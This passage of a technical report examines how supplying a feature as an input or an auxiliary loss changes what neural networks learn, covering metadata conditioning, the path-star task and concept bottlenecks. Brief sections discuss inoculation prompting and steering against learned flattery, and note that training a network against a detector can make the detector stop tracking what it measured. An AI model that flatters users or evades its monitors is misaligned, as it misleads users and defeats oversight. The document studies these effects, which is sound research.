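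The researchers also give a mathematical account of the deviation for a very wide network with one hidden layer. A feature's influence depends on its amplification times a quantity μ, which increases with predictivity. For agreement rates of 85% and 90%, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so by this account amplifying the less reliable feature by a factor of 1.24 is enough to make the network favour it. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, and the effect could be very small in practice because the difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

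Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used such data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they give a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer. Availability is just as hard to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which applies the two concepts to both simple networks and transformers, lists several competing definitions and chooses a very specific measure, the number of bits whose sum a network must classify as odd or even.

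*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) also limits how far the older results generalise. It treats learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. A complex rule takes a fixed number of extra bits to describe, while the bits needed to correct a simple rule's errors grow with each added example. A feature that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits per example to correct, so a perfect rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description after about 35,000 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the way this predicts. Shah and colleagues' networks might therefore have switched to the perfectly predictive numbers with enough data. But where the simple feature is already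 perfect, the complex one never gives a shorter description, however much data there is.

There are fewer results for large models. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) studies CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures with captions, and finds that some tasks benefit more from simplicity bias than others. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that transformers have the bias too. Once a language model recognises a familiar phrase, its loss on that text falls even if it has learned nothing about the meaning. As a remedy, the paper proposes repeating or rewording the training examples whose loss stays high.

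A dog flag in a fixed place is about as available as a feature can be, because later layers can read it with a single weight. During label injection, the flag also carried the true label. This evidence suggests that a network trained with the flag from the start would rely heavily on it and might never develop its own dog detector.

### When the older source already does the job

Phi-3-Mini had a detector for dogs before it had a flag. The toy model can represent this with the old encoding as the weak source, the new flag as the strong source, and starting weights of w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0. The old encoding already gives the right answer, so e and both gradients are zero, and neither weight changes even though the flag is three times as strong.

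The table shows the result of training when the old encoding initially supplies none, half or all of the output. In the two-layer model, the flag's path weight starts at 0.01. In the first row, the old encoding's path weight also starts at 0.01.

| Output supplied by the old encoding at the start | Final split, one layer (flag / old encoding) | Final split, two layers (flag / old encoding) |
|---|---|---|
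| None | 90 / 10 | 97 / 3 |
| Half | 45 / 55 | 15 / 85 |
| All | 0 / 100 | 3 / 97 |

In the middle row, the old encoding's contribution goes up. As long as the output falls short of the target, training pushes both sources in the same direction, so adding the flag can slow the old encoding's growth but doesn't shrink it. The small drop in the last row occurs because the flag's starting weight makes the output slightly too large, and training corrects the excess. With two layers, training favours the old encoding even more strongly, because its path starts out much larger and larger paths grow faster.

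Kleinman and colleagues observed the same inertia in a trained network with four layers per path. They blocked one path for the first 150 passes through the data, and the other path learned every feature. After they unblocked the first path, it took over none of them. When they also permanently prevented the other path from learning one feature, the first path learned only that feature after it was unblocked.

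By analogy, a trained language model should take up a new flag mainly for whatever its own encodings fail to provide. Ye and Cui's flags provided new information in the first stage, since a label could reveal that a dog would appear later in the text. That would explain why later layers came to read the flags, but not why the old encodings would fade. Shah and colleagues' proof doesn't explain the fading either. It shows that the weights on the complex feature stay close to their random starting values, so the network never learns the feature. Starvation therefore explains why an encoding doesn't form, but not why an existing one would erode.

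### What could wear an old encoding away

One candidate is *weight decay*, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights. In the toy model the penalty is (λ/2)·(w₁² + w₂²), where λ sets its strength. Using the old encoding alone requires w₂ = 1, so the squared weights add up to 1. Using the flag alone requires w₁ = ⅓, for a total of about 0.11. The smallest total that still gives the right answer is 0.10, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. This is the 90–10 split again, but now training moves towards it from any starting point, including one where the model uses only the old encoding.

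With two layers, the network stops using the old encoding altogether. The penalty a² + b² for a path weight p is smallest when a and b both equal √p, which makes it 2p. The penalty for using a source is then proportional to its contribution, at 2 per unit of output for the old encoding and ⅔ for the flag. Shifting any of the old encoding's contribution to the flag therefore lowers the total penalty, so the minimum uses only the flag.

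Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem supports this explanation because it describes the end point of training with weight decay. In their linearised network, training reaches the same end point from any starting weights. Strengthening one feature after training has finished and then resuming training must therefore reduce the network's response to the other feature, even though the network had already learned it.

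Weight decay works slowly in the one-layer model. Each training step closes a fraction of the remaining gap equal to the learning rate times λ. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.00001 and λ of 0.1, that fraction is one millionth, so 10,000 steps would close about 1% of the gap. A learning rate ten times higher would close about 10%. Ye and Cui report neither setting, so nobody can calculate the effect in their run. But unless they used unusually strong weight decay or trained for a very long time, weight decay alone seems unlikely to have caused the probe drops they found.

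*Noise* in the sources can act much faster. Suppose that the flag and the old encoding are equally strong but each adds its own random error to f, with variance 0.1 for the flag and 0.4 for the old encoding. The expected squared error of the output is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.1·w₁² + 0.4·w₂²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 0.1·w₁ = 0.4·w₂, so the best weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, with w₁ about 0.74 and w₂ about 0.19. Adding the flag therefore cuts the best weight for the old encoding from 0.71 to about 0.19, a drop of almost three quarters, without any weight decay.

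This happens because a noisy source adds errors as well as information. When the old encoding was the only source, the network could not use it without also taking in its errors. With a better source available, lowering w₂ removes some of those errors, which reduces the ordinary task loss from the first step. If the flag had no noise at all, the best weights would be 1 on the flag and 0 on the old encoding. Label injection comes close to this extreme, since the injected labels never fluctuate while the model's own estimate of the topic does.

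This case isn't quite the extreme, because the labels were rough. The old encoding may also track where in the text dogs come up, which a single label for the whole text can't show. If so, the two sources carry somewhat different information, and the best solution uses both. In the second stage, the model computes the flag from its own activations. If the flag only copied the old encoding, it would also copy that encoding's errors, and later layers would gain nothing by switching to the flag.

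Each training step uses a small random sample of the data, which makes training noisy. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that noisy steps can erase structure left over from a network's starting weights, while smooth, noise-free descent might preserve it. If noise can also erase structure left over from earlier training, it could gradually remove an encoding that no longer affects the loss.

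The remaining explanation, which is Ye and Cui's own, is *competition for limited dimensions*. The noisy example shows how a flag could make an old encoding vulnerable to this competition. The expected squared error is 1 with neither source and 0.286 with the old encoding alone, so the encoding reduces the error by about 0.71. The error is 0.091 with the flag alone and 0.074 with both, so when the flag is present the encoding reduces the error by only 0.017. Giving the encoding's space to a different feature that lowers the loss by 0.02 would therefore improve the total loss only when the flag is present. This kind of erosion needs both a reliable flag and another feature that could use the space.

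A different change to the experiment would test each cause. If weight decay is responsible, turning it off should stop the erosion. If noise is responsible, injecting wrong labels in, say, one text out of five should protect the old encodings. If competition is responsible, widening the residual stream should protect them. Ye and Cui report none of these tests.

### Losing a reader and losing the encoding

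So far, "the old encoding shrinks" has meant that its contribution to the output shrinks. That contribution depends on both the layers that write the encoding into the activations and the later layers that read it. In the two-layer toy model, a writes the encoding, b reads it, and a probe between them measures only what a has written.

Suppose the old encoding has a path weight of 1, from a strong writer (a = 2) and a weak reader (b = 0.5). Adding a noiseless flag makes the best path weight for the noisy old encoding zero. Kleinman and colleagues note that gradient descent in such a network keeps the difference between the squared weights constant, and a² − b² starts at 3.75. When the path weight reaches zero, b must therefore be zero and a must be √3.75, or about 1.94. The network no longer reads the old encoding but still writes it at 97% of its original strength.

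If the weights start the other way round, with a = 0.5 and b = 2, the writer falls to zero and the reader does not. Both networks change behaviour in exactly the same way and end up relying entirely on the flag. A probe would find the old encoding intact in one and missing in the other, as with the invented networks C and D at the start of this report.

The task loss is also fairly unlikely to remove an encoding that the rest of the network doesn't read. The gradient for a contains b as a factor, so once b is zero the loss neither maintains nor removes the encoding. Weight decay will continue to shrink it, but a probe can compensate with larger weights. The probe fails only when the signal is too faint to distinguish from other activity, or when the network has overwritten it. This fits Huang and Chang's finding, described earlier, that probes can recover information whose removal has no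 effect on the answer.

Ye and Cui's probe drops therefore suggest that something changed on the writing side, since a loss of readers alone wouldn't have caused them. The cause could have been noise, if the encoding's writers were weak relative to its readers, or competition, if something else filled the space.

In a transformer, many later computations usually use the same encoding, and the second stage of the flag experiment added another. The model had to detect dogs from its own activations to set the dogs flag, so training now also favoured keeping the encoding in the early layers. The flags became reliable at layer 5, but Ye and Cui probed only layer 10, where later computations could already use the flag instead. If the flag made the old encoding redundant, the encoding should weaken only slightly before layer 5 and more after it. If fine-tuning had instead degraded the model's representation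 of dogs in general, the encoding should weaken in the early layers too.

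## What models fail to learn when the feature is given as input

Supplying a feature signal as an input makes it easiest to test whether a network that has always had the signal learns to detect the feature on its own, because researchers can withhold the signal after training. Most of the networks below had their signal from the start, so testing them can show which abilities never formed, but not whether existing ones eroded.

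### Web domains in front of training texts

Gao and colleagues put web domains before their training texts but calculated the loss only on the texts, so their models never had to predict where a text came from. The main models had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 160 billion tokens. They then tested the models on ten standard sets of questions without supplying a domain.

| Training text | Average score without a domain |
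|---|---|
| Never with a domain | 55.7 |
| Always with a domain | 50.3 |
| 90% with a domain and 10% without, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| First 90% with a domain, last 10% without | 56.7 |

The model that had always seen a domain lost 5.4 points on average, but the loss was uneven. Its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 37.2% on commonsense questions and from 42.7% to 28.8% on the harder of two science tests. These two drops account for about three quarters of the total. The model lost only 2.7 points on the easier science test and gained 5.8 on a test of truthfulness, so it hadn't simply become worse at handling text. Gao and colleagues don't report how it scored with a suitable domain restored. Without that score, we can't tell whether the model had the knowledge but needed the signal to use it, or had learned less in the first place.

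The last row of the table favours the first explanation. The final phase without domains used 16 billion tokens and produced a better model than ordinary training did. The ordinary model scored only 48.7 after its first 16 billion tokens, so that many tokens are far too few to teach a model most of what these tests require. The comparison is rough, because the two phases came at different points in training and used different step sizes. Still, the model must already have learned most of what it needed before the final phase, and mainly had to learn to use it without a domain in front of the text. A longer final phase brought little more. The average score was 56.8 when the phase took up 20% of training and 56.2 when it took up 30%.

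The finished model still responded to domains when given them. On commonsense questions without worked examples, it scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with the domain of a trivia site and 53.6% with the domain of a message board known for offensive posts. It therefore resembles the invented network B, which used its signal but could also do the task without it.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain name with a fixed random string, and the average stayed at 56.7. Evidently the meaning of a name like "wikipedia" didn't matter, only which texts shared a label. In another version, a second language model wrote a short topic label for each text, such as "technology leader biography", and the average was 56.6. These labels are the closest match to a dog flag, since the text determines them. Both variants included the final training phase without labels, so they don't show how badly a model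 performs if it is trained with topic labels throughout and then tested without them.

### Which grammar produced this sentence?

Test scores are indirect evidence about the supplied feature. Gao and colleagues didn't check whether their models could tell where a text came from. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* describes a direct check that used an artificial language whose hidden properties the researchers controlled.

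They built each sentence in five stages, replacing every symbol with two or three new ones at each stage. For each stage, they first picked one of two sets of replacement rules at random, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The metadata in front of a sentence showed which sets they had picked for the first one, three or five stages. Half of the training sentences had this metadata, and the other half had blank tokens in its place. For a comparison network, they put blank tokens in front of every sentence.

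The researchers then removed the metadata and used probes to read the rule choices from the networks' activations. After five tokens of a sentence, the probes did no better than guessing on the networks trained with three or five stages revealed, but much better on the comparison network. After 50 or 100 tokens, most of this gap had closed.

The researchers also gave each network the opening of a sentence, and the table shows how often the network finished it grammatically.

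| Stages revealed in training | 5-token opening | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With a five-token opening, the networks trained with the most metadata failed almost completely. With longer openings, the networks trained with one or three stages usually did slightly better than the comparison network. Training with all five stages had no clear benefit at any length.

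To explain the pattern, the researchers split the prediction into two parts. Let j be the metadata. Without it, the probability of a continuation is

p(continuation | opening) = Σⱼ p(continuation | opening, j) · p(j | opening)

The first factor is what to write once the grammar is known, and the second is a guess at the grammar. Supplying j gives the network good practice at the first but none at the second. This lack of practice does little harm when the opening is long, because the grammar is then easy to guess.

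This account fits the table but is hard to reconcile with another result. Without metadata, all four networks had almost the same next-token loss, even early in the sentence. At position five, the loss was 0.8867 for the comparison network and 0.8866 for the one that had seen all five stages. If the second network couldn't guess the grammar from a short opening, its predictions there should have been worse. The researchers suggest that it guesses the grammar less well but uses its guesses better, and that the two effects cancel out on average. It would be a remarkable coincidence for them to cancel at every position.

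The way the researchers generated sentences might explain the mismatch. With a one-token opening, the network that had seen one stage scored 20% with a spread of 40 points. Five trials would give that result if one always succeeded and the other four always failed. Very short openings therefore seem to have produced only a few different sentences. One slightly wrong preference, repeated in all of them, could give 0% while hardly changing the average loss. The probe result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the networks had learned less about inferring the grammar.

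The networks still worked out the grammar badly from short openings, even though half of the sentences came without metadata and training kept rewarding them for doing it themselves. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, 10% of text without a domain was enough for good scores. But their main tests put five worked examples before each question, which gave the model plenty of text to work from, so a weakness on short prompts could easily have gone unnoticed.

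### When the input contains part of the answer

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have got those earlier tokens wrong. This is called *teacher forcing*. When the text is a question followed by an answer, the model receives most of the answer as input. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can keep the model from learning the hardest part of the task.

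They designed a puzzle to demonstrate it. Several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of all the connections, the central node and the end of one path, and has to write out that path from the centre. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
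- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

If the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The model sees nine connections in random order, such as 9→1, 10→6 and 8→2, so it can't tell at a glance which of them form a path. During training it has to make these predictions:

| Next node | Part of the answer already shown | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | Choose between 5, 8 and 9 by tracing back from 7 to 2 to 8 |
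| 2 | 4, 8 | Find the only connection that leads out of 8 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Find the only connection that leads out of 2 |

The last two predictions need only a lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Once the model has learned the lookup, it predicts 2 and 7 with near certainty, and their share of the loss falls to almost zero. If the model guesses evenly among the three paths, the loss on the first step is still ln 3 ≈ 1.1, but that is the only error left to learn from.

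Without the cheat, learning to predict the later nodes would have helped the model predict the earlier ones. A model that had to predict 2 before seeing 8 could look for the node just before 7, then find 8 by taking one more step back. Teacher forcing supplies 8, so the model can predict 2 without learning to step backwards. This is close to gradient starvation, except that the easy source for 2 keeps the model from learning something that would have helped it predict 8, rather than a harder way to predict 2 itself.

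Learning to trace back from the first step alone may be very hard. Suppose each backward step could be any of ten operations and only one is right. A five-step path then allows 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct operations still gives the wrong node, so a partly correct combination earns no reward. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search takes exponential time under assumptions of this kind. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove real networks must search this way. A network that applies the same operation at every step has only ten possibilities to try.

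Researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer, the older language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design. On new graphs, the networks found the right path 48.5–49.8% of the time when there were two paths, 19.1–20.2% with five, and 8.1–10.3% with ten. These rates are almost exactly those of guessing, although the networks had fitted their training graphs perfectly.

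Bachmann and Nagarajan then put a randomly chosen first node into the answer and let the networks continue. In these same graphs, the networks followed the path from that node to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The same thing happens when the model writes the whole answer itself. It guesses the first node and then follows the path from its guess.

Two changes to the training confirm that the model could have learned the task. In the first, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the input with meaningless tokens, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then solved the five-path graphs 99.0% of the time and the ten-path graphs 97.8% of the time. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if learning each node made the one before it easier to learn. But it scored zero on graphs with two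 paths of length 20, the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graphs, and Mamba failed on all of them. Without the supplied answer, the model has to learn the hard step to do well, but the whole task can become too hard to learn.

The second change kept the teacher but reversed the answer, so the model wrote 7, 2, 8, 4. Nearly all the networks then scored above 96%. Seeing part of the answer is evidently harmless in itself. It does damage in the original order because it makes the later predictions too easy to teach the skill that the first prediction requires.

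### How much of the failure comes from the supply?

Frydenlund reproduced the failure with ten times as many training graphs, then removed the rest of the path so that the model only had to predict the first node. The model now had no cheat to learn, but it still failed in all 11 attempts at every graph size. The cheat therefore leaves the model about as badly off as if it had never trained on the later nodes, but doesn't actively interfere with learning the right solution. Frydenlund reports that Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the same test and agree.

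He also found conditions in which the model learned the task despite teacher forcing. He listed the connections of each path together and in order, shuffled only the order of the paths, and put the question before the graph. All 11 attempts then succeeded, with two to five paths. With the question after the graph, all attempts succeeded on two paths, but only 36% did on three and 9% on four or five. Shuffling the individual connections brought the success rate back to zero even with the question first. The cheat was available in all these conditions, so supplying most of the answer is not enough to cause the failure. The remaining task must also be too hard to learn from the first node alone.

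In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) restored some of the missing practice by training networks to predict several upcoming tokens at once. The networks still wrote one token at a time when tested. In the example above, such a network has to predict both 8 and 2 when it has seen only 4, so it can't find 2 by looking up what follows 8. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training graphs. Ordinary training stayed at 50% however many graphs they used.

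The same researchers also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every step and the model can't get the answer by lookup. Ordinary training began to work on these trees and improved with more data, which supports the claim that the cheat had been part of the problem. But predicting extra tokens still worked better in most settings, so it must also help in other ways. Huang and colleagues analyzed a two-layer transformer and conclude that the extra prediction gives the first layer a cleaner training signal of its own.

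The remedy doesn't always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks that predicted four tokens at once failed on graphs with five paths of length five. Only a network that had also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved every test graph. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy from models that fill in hidden tokens in any order, while an ordinary language model did no better than guessing. However, the successful models varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

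*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation, because a transformer can learn the solution once the training objective changes. That seems right, though Frydenlund's results show the layout of the graph matters too. It is less clear how often the failure occurs outside puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version in three-digit addition, where hiding the answer let the network learn from fewer examples. They suggest that a model trained on stories might fail to learn how authors plan a twist, since the earlier events make the resolution easy to predict. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

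### Facts that stay in a database

In the cases so far, the model could in principle have worked out the supplied feature from the rest of its input. It can't work out a person's date of birth this way, so it must either be given the date or have memorized it. Zhao and colleagues proposed *limited memory language models* in 2025 to keep such facts out of the model's weights. Where a training text states a fact, the model learns to write a database query. The database supplies the value, and the training program excludes the value's tokens from the loss.

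The model learns to request the date and use the reply, but the loss doesn't reward it for recalling the date. Gao and colleagues excluded their web domains from the loss in the same way. Removing the database should do much more harm than removing the domains, because a model can still use clues in the text when the domain is missing but has no such clues to a date of birth. A short final phase of training couldn't restore the date unless the training texts contained it. The advantage of using a database is that someone can correct a fact by changing its entry.

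The more thoroughly the training texts are marked, the more completely this keeps facts out of the weights. If the same date also appears in an unmarked passage, it counts towards the loss as usual and the model can memorise it there.

### Supplying a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Developers sometimes supply a trait during training to keep the model from learning it. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model on answers that contain useful information but also flatter the user. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to be flattering to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Preventative steering* instead adds a vector for flattery to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Both methods appeared in 2025.

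The error equation from the previous section shows why this could work. Let the training answers require flattery of strength 1, and let the instruction or vector supply s of it. If the change in the weights contributes w, the remaining error is

e = 1 − s − w

Without the instruction, training raises w to 1. If s is 0.9, training stops at w = 0.1, and only that amount remains after the developer removes the instruction. If s is 1.2, the instruction makes the model more flattering than the training answers. The equation then implies that w falls to −0.2, so without the instruction the model would be less flattering than it was before fine-tuning.

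This calculation assumes that the two contributions add up. The model might instead learn to flatter strongly whenever it sees the instruction. It would look equally well behaved without the instruction, but its weights would have changed a great deal, and a similar instruction could bring the flattery back. Testing only without the instruction can't distinguish these explanations. It would help to also measure flattery with the instruction before and after fine-tuning, because a large increase is expected only if the model has learned to flatter in response to the instruction.

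Inoculation prompting also requires the developer to know which bad behaviour the training data will encourage. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* introduces *evaluation-conditioned training*, which instead labels each training example with a description of how its answer will be judged, then uses a label for a better judge after training. In a small test with politically slanted articles, this lowered bias scores by 41.8% compared with a model trained on shuffled labels. The original model had already passed 97.5% of objectivity checks, so the labels mainly limited damage from the fine-tuning.

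### A supplied feature can change what else the network keeps

In all these cases, the prediction targets came from outside the network. A network that partly determines its own targets may respond differently to a supplied feature. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) studies this in *joint-embedding predictive architectures*, or JEPAs. In a JEPA, an encoder turns each observation into a vector, and a predictor uses that vector to predict the vector for the next observation. A penalty keeps the encoder from giving every observation the same vector, which would make the task trivial.

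When the vector is too short to hold everything, the encoder has to leave some features out. Levy and colleagues show that ideal training keeps the set of features S whose next values are least uncertain, given their current values and any side information U that the predictor receives:

H(S at the next step | S now, U)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits, and the comparison covers only sets that fill the available space. A feature can therefore be worth keeping because it is predictable or because it helps predict the others. For example, a traffic light that changes at random may be worth keeping because its colour determines whether a cyclist will stop.

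Supplying a feature to the predictor can make room in the encoder's vector for a different feature. Suppose a coin C lands heads or tails at random at each step, D always shows what C showed one step earlier, and the vector has room for only one of them. If the vector holds C, the next C is uncertain by one bit. If it holds D, the next D is also uncertain by one bit, because it depends on the current C, which isn't in the vector. When the predictor receives C separately, the next D becomes certain while the next C remains random, so the encoder should keep D.

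Levy and colleagues tested a noisier version with a grid of four small pictures, with A paired with B and C with D. From one frame to the next, a picture could be copied to its partner's position, and otherwise a new picture appeared. The main vector had only three entries. The researchers gave the current picture C to the predictor through a second encoder, varied how often C was copied to D, and used probes to see what the main vector contained.

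D became easier to read from the main vector when the chance of copying was at least 75%, as the theory predicts, but harder to read at 60%. C became harder to read only at the highest chance of copying, even though the predictor now received it separately in every run. One likely reason is that copying also went from D to C, which made the next C partly predictable, unlike the coin in the example. Storing C in the vector could therefore still help with prediction.

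The theory doesn't explain all of the changes. Picture A became easier to read at every setting and B harder at most of them, although nothing about that pair had changed and the theory assigns value only to A and B together. The second encoder added capacity as well as information, so either could have contributed to the changes. Because the experiment used tiny vectors and three training runs per setting, it is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. The probes read only the main vector, so their results also show what information would remain if the extra input were disconnected.

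### Where supplying a feature prevents learning

In these cases, a network tends not to learn to infer the supplied feature from its other inputs when nothing else in training rewards that inference enough. Training gave the web-domain models little incentive to identify a text's source, and it gave the path-finding networks little usable practice at tracing a route backwards. Networks usually do learn to use the feature well once they have it. The path-finding networks followed any path from its first node almost perfectly, and the grammar networks had lower next-token loss when they received the metadata.

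How often the signal is missing during training does not reliably predict how well the network will do without it. Gao and colleagues' models did well on long prompts after training with domains missing from only a tenth of the text, while the grammar networks had no metadata for half of their sentences and still did poorly on short ones. Frydenlund's networks failed even when he removed the supplied answer altogether, because the remaining task was too hard to learn. The JEPA is a different kind of exception, since its encoder could either keep the supplied feature or use the space for something else.

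## What a loss on the signal's output teaches the rest of the network

A network that receives a feature as an input only has to learn to use it. If an internal unit supplies the feature instead, an auxiliary loss on that unit's output can train the network to compute it, but later layers can learn to use it only from the task loss.

### Which weights each loss changes

Take a network that computes a signal c from its input x, then an answer ŷ from c. Let θ stand for the weights that compute c and φ for the weights that compute ŷ. The auxiliary loss L_c compares the signal with its label, and the task loss L_y compares the answer with the correct one. The gradients of the auxiliary loss are

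∂L_c/∂θ = (∂L_c/∂c)·(∂c/∂θ) and ∂L_c/∂φ = 0

and the gradients of the task loss are

∂L_y/∂θ = (∂L_y/∂ŷ)·(∂ŷ/∂c)·(∂c/∂θ) and ∂L_y/∂φ = (∂L_y/∂ŷ)·(∂ŷ/∂φ)

Because ∂L_c/∂φ is zero, only the task loss, not the auxiliary loss, changes the weights that read the signal. Its gradient also reaches θ through the factor ∂ŷ/∂c, which measures how strongly the answer responds to the signal. So once later layers read the signal, the task loss starts to change what the signal contains.

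Most networks also have paths from input to answer that avoid the signal. Suppose the signal is c = a·x and the answer is ŷ = b·c + d·x, and both should equal x. A network that already does its task well could start with a = b = 0 and d = 1. The auxiliary loss raises a to 1, which makes the signal perfect, but b stays at 0 because the task error is zero throughout. The network ends up like the invented network A, whose accurate flag had no effect on its output.

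In a transformer, a loss on a flag in layer 10 can't change the weights of layer 11 or any later layer. Ye and Cui's position loss covered the flags at every layer, so it did train the later layers, but only to keep the flags correct.

### The same feature as an input and as an output

A loss on the signal's output can still affect the rest of the network, because the weights that compute the signal usually compute other things too. Caruana and de Sa (1996) found in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* that some features help a network more as extra outputs to predict than as extra inputs.

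The main task was to compute the sum of two numbers, A and B, squashed into the range from 0 to 1. The network received each number as a 10-digit binary code and had only 50 training examples. The extra feature was the difference A − B, squashed in the same way. Over 50 runs, the average error was 0.0648 without the extra feature, 0.0647 with it as an input and 0.0631 with it as an output. Only using the feature as an output differed significantly from leaving it out, with a small improvement of about 2.6%.

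When A and B are random, their difference carries almost no information about their sum, so it is a poor input. But a network that has to predict the difference as an extra output must first work out A and B from the binary codes, and it can then use the same two numbers for the sum. The loss on the extra output therefore helps the network learn the sum without making it depend on that output.

In a second experiment, the extra features were A and B themselves with random noise added. With little noise, they helped more as inputs because the network no longer had to decode the binary numbers. As the noise grew, they became more useful as outputs, and at some noise levels the network did worse with them as inputs than without them.

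Caruana and de Sa's explanation anticipates gradient starvation. They propose that as the network comes to depend on the noisy inputs, less error remains to train it to decode the clean binary ones, so it depends less on those. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They measured only the final error, and didn't probe the hidden layer or remove the noisy inputs after training.

Koh and colleagues saw a similar benefit on real images. Their standard network misidentified 17.5% of birds. When they trained it to predict 112 attributes, such as wing colour, as extra outputs, the error fell to 16.2%.

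### Using one loss to promote or suppress a feature

Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Stethoscopes*, describe a tool that can either encourage a network to represent a feature or discourage it. A *neural stethoscope* is a small network that reads one layer of a larger one and learns to predict a chosen property. The larger network trains on

total loss = task loss + λ·stethoscope loss

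When λ is zero, the stethoscope is an ordinary probe and does not affect the network it reads. When λ is positive, it is an auxiliary loss that makes the property easier to read. When λ is negative, the larger network is trained to increase the stethoscope's error, while the stethoscope is still trained to reduce it.

The test used simulated towers of blocks, and the network had to predict from a picture whether a tower would stand. A tower is *globally stable* if, at every joint, the blocks below support the centre of mass of everything above. It is *locally stable* if each block would stay in place with nothing on top of it. Local stability doesn't determine whether the tower stands, but it is easy to confuse with global stability in a picture. The two always agreed in "easy" towers and always disagreed in "hard" ones.

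A network trained only on hard towers scored 51% on a mixture of both kinds, no better than guessing. The researchers then added a stethoscope trained to predict where a tower would give way. Accuracy improved substantially when λ was between 0.5 and 16, and a later version of the paper reports a rise from 51% to 90%. The final answer never passed through the stethoscope, so the gain must have come from changes in the layers that the stethoscope shared with the main network. The extra labels also contained more detail than "stands" or "falls", and supplying that detail in another way might also have helped.

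When the network trained only on easy towers, its accuracy averaged 82%, and its error rate was 13 times as high on hard towers as on easy ones, which works out to roughly 33% and 3%. A stethoscope for local stability lowered accuracy on hard towers when λ was positive and raised it when λ was negative. A positive λ encouraged the network to represent local stability, a cue that gave the wrong answer on every hard tower.

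Fuchs and colleagues also tested a supplied signal by giving a network a picture of a handwritten digit and a separate hint that named the digit. The hint was always right during training and random afterwards. An ordinarily trained network relied on the hint and made almost no use of the picture. When a stethoscope with a negative λ read the hint's path, the network learned to suppress the hint and had to recognise digits from the pictures.

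A network can still contain information that a stethoscope fails to detect. After training the block-tower network with a negative λ, the researchers froze it and kept training the stethoscope, which then predicted local stability as well as a stethoscope on an ordinary network. More generally, rewarding a network for producing a particular reading on a detector can stop that reading from tracking what it used to measure.

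### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, the signal is the output of the *concept predictor*. The *label predictor* receives no other input, so it has to use the concepts to do better than guessing. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train these two parts.

| Training | What the concept predictor learns from | What the label predictor learns from | Does the task loss change the concept predictor? |
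|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concepts | No |
| Sequential | Concept labels | Outputs of the finished concept predictor | No |
| Joint | Concept labels and the task | Outputs of the concept predictor while it is still learning | Yes |

Joint training minimises L_y + λ·L_c, so a larger λ gives the concept labels more influence. On birds, joint training reduced the species error to 19.9%, from about 24% with the other two methods, which closed most of the gap to the standard network. It didn't appear to make the concept predictions less accurate, since their error was 3.1%, compared with 3.4% for the other methods.

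Part of the improvement may be legitimate, since joint training can reduce the particular concept errors that matter most for the species. But it also allows the network to store other information in the concept units. The gradient that reaches a concept unit is

∂L_y/∂c + λ·∂L_c/∂c

Only the second term depends on the concept label. The first term pushes the unit towards any value that improves the answer, regardless of what the concept means.

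For example, suppose crows and blackbirds both have black wings and no other concept on the list separates them. The right value for "black wings" is 1 for both. If the unit outputs 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for blackbirds, both count as "present", and the concept accuracy is perfect. A label predictor that uses the exact number can still tell the two species apart.

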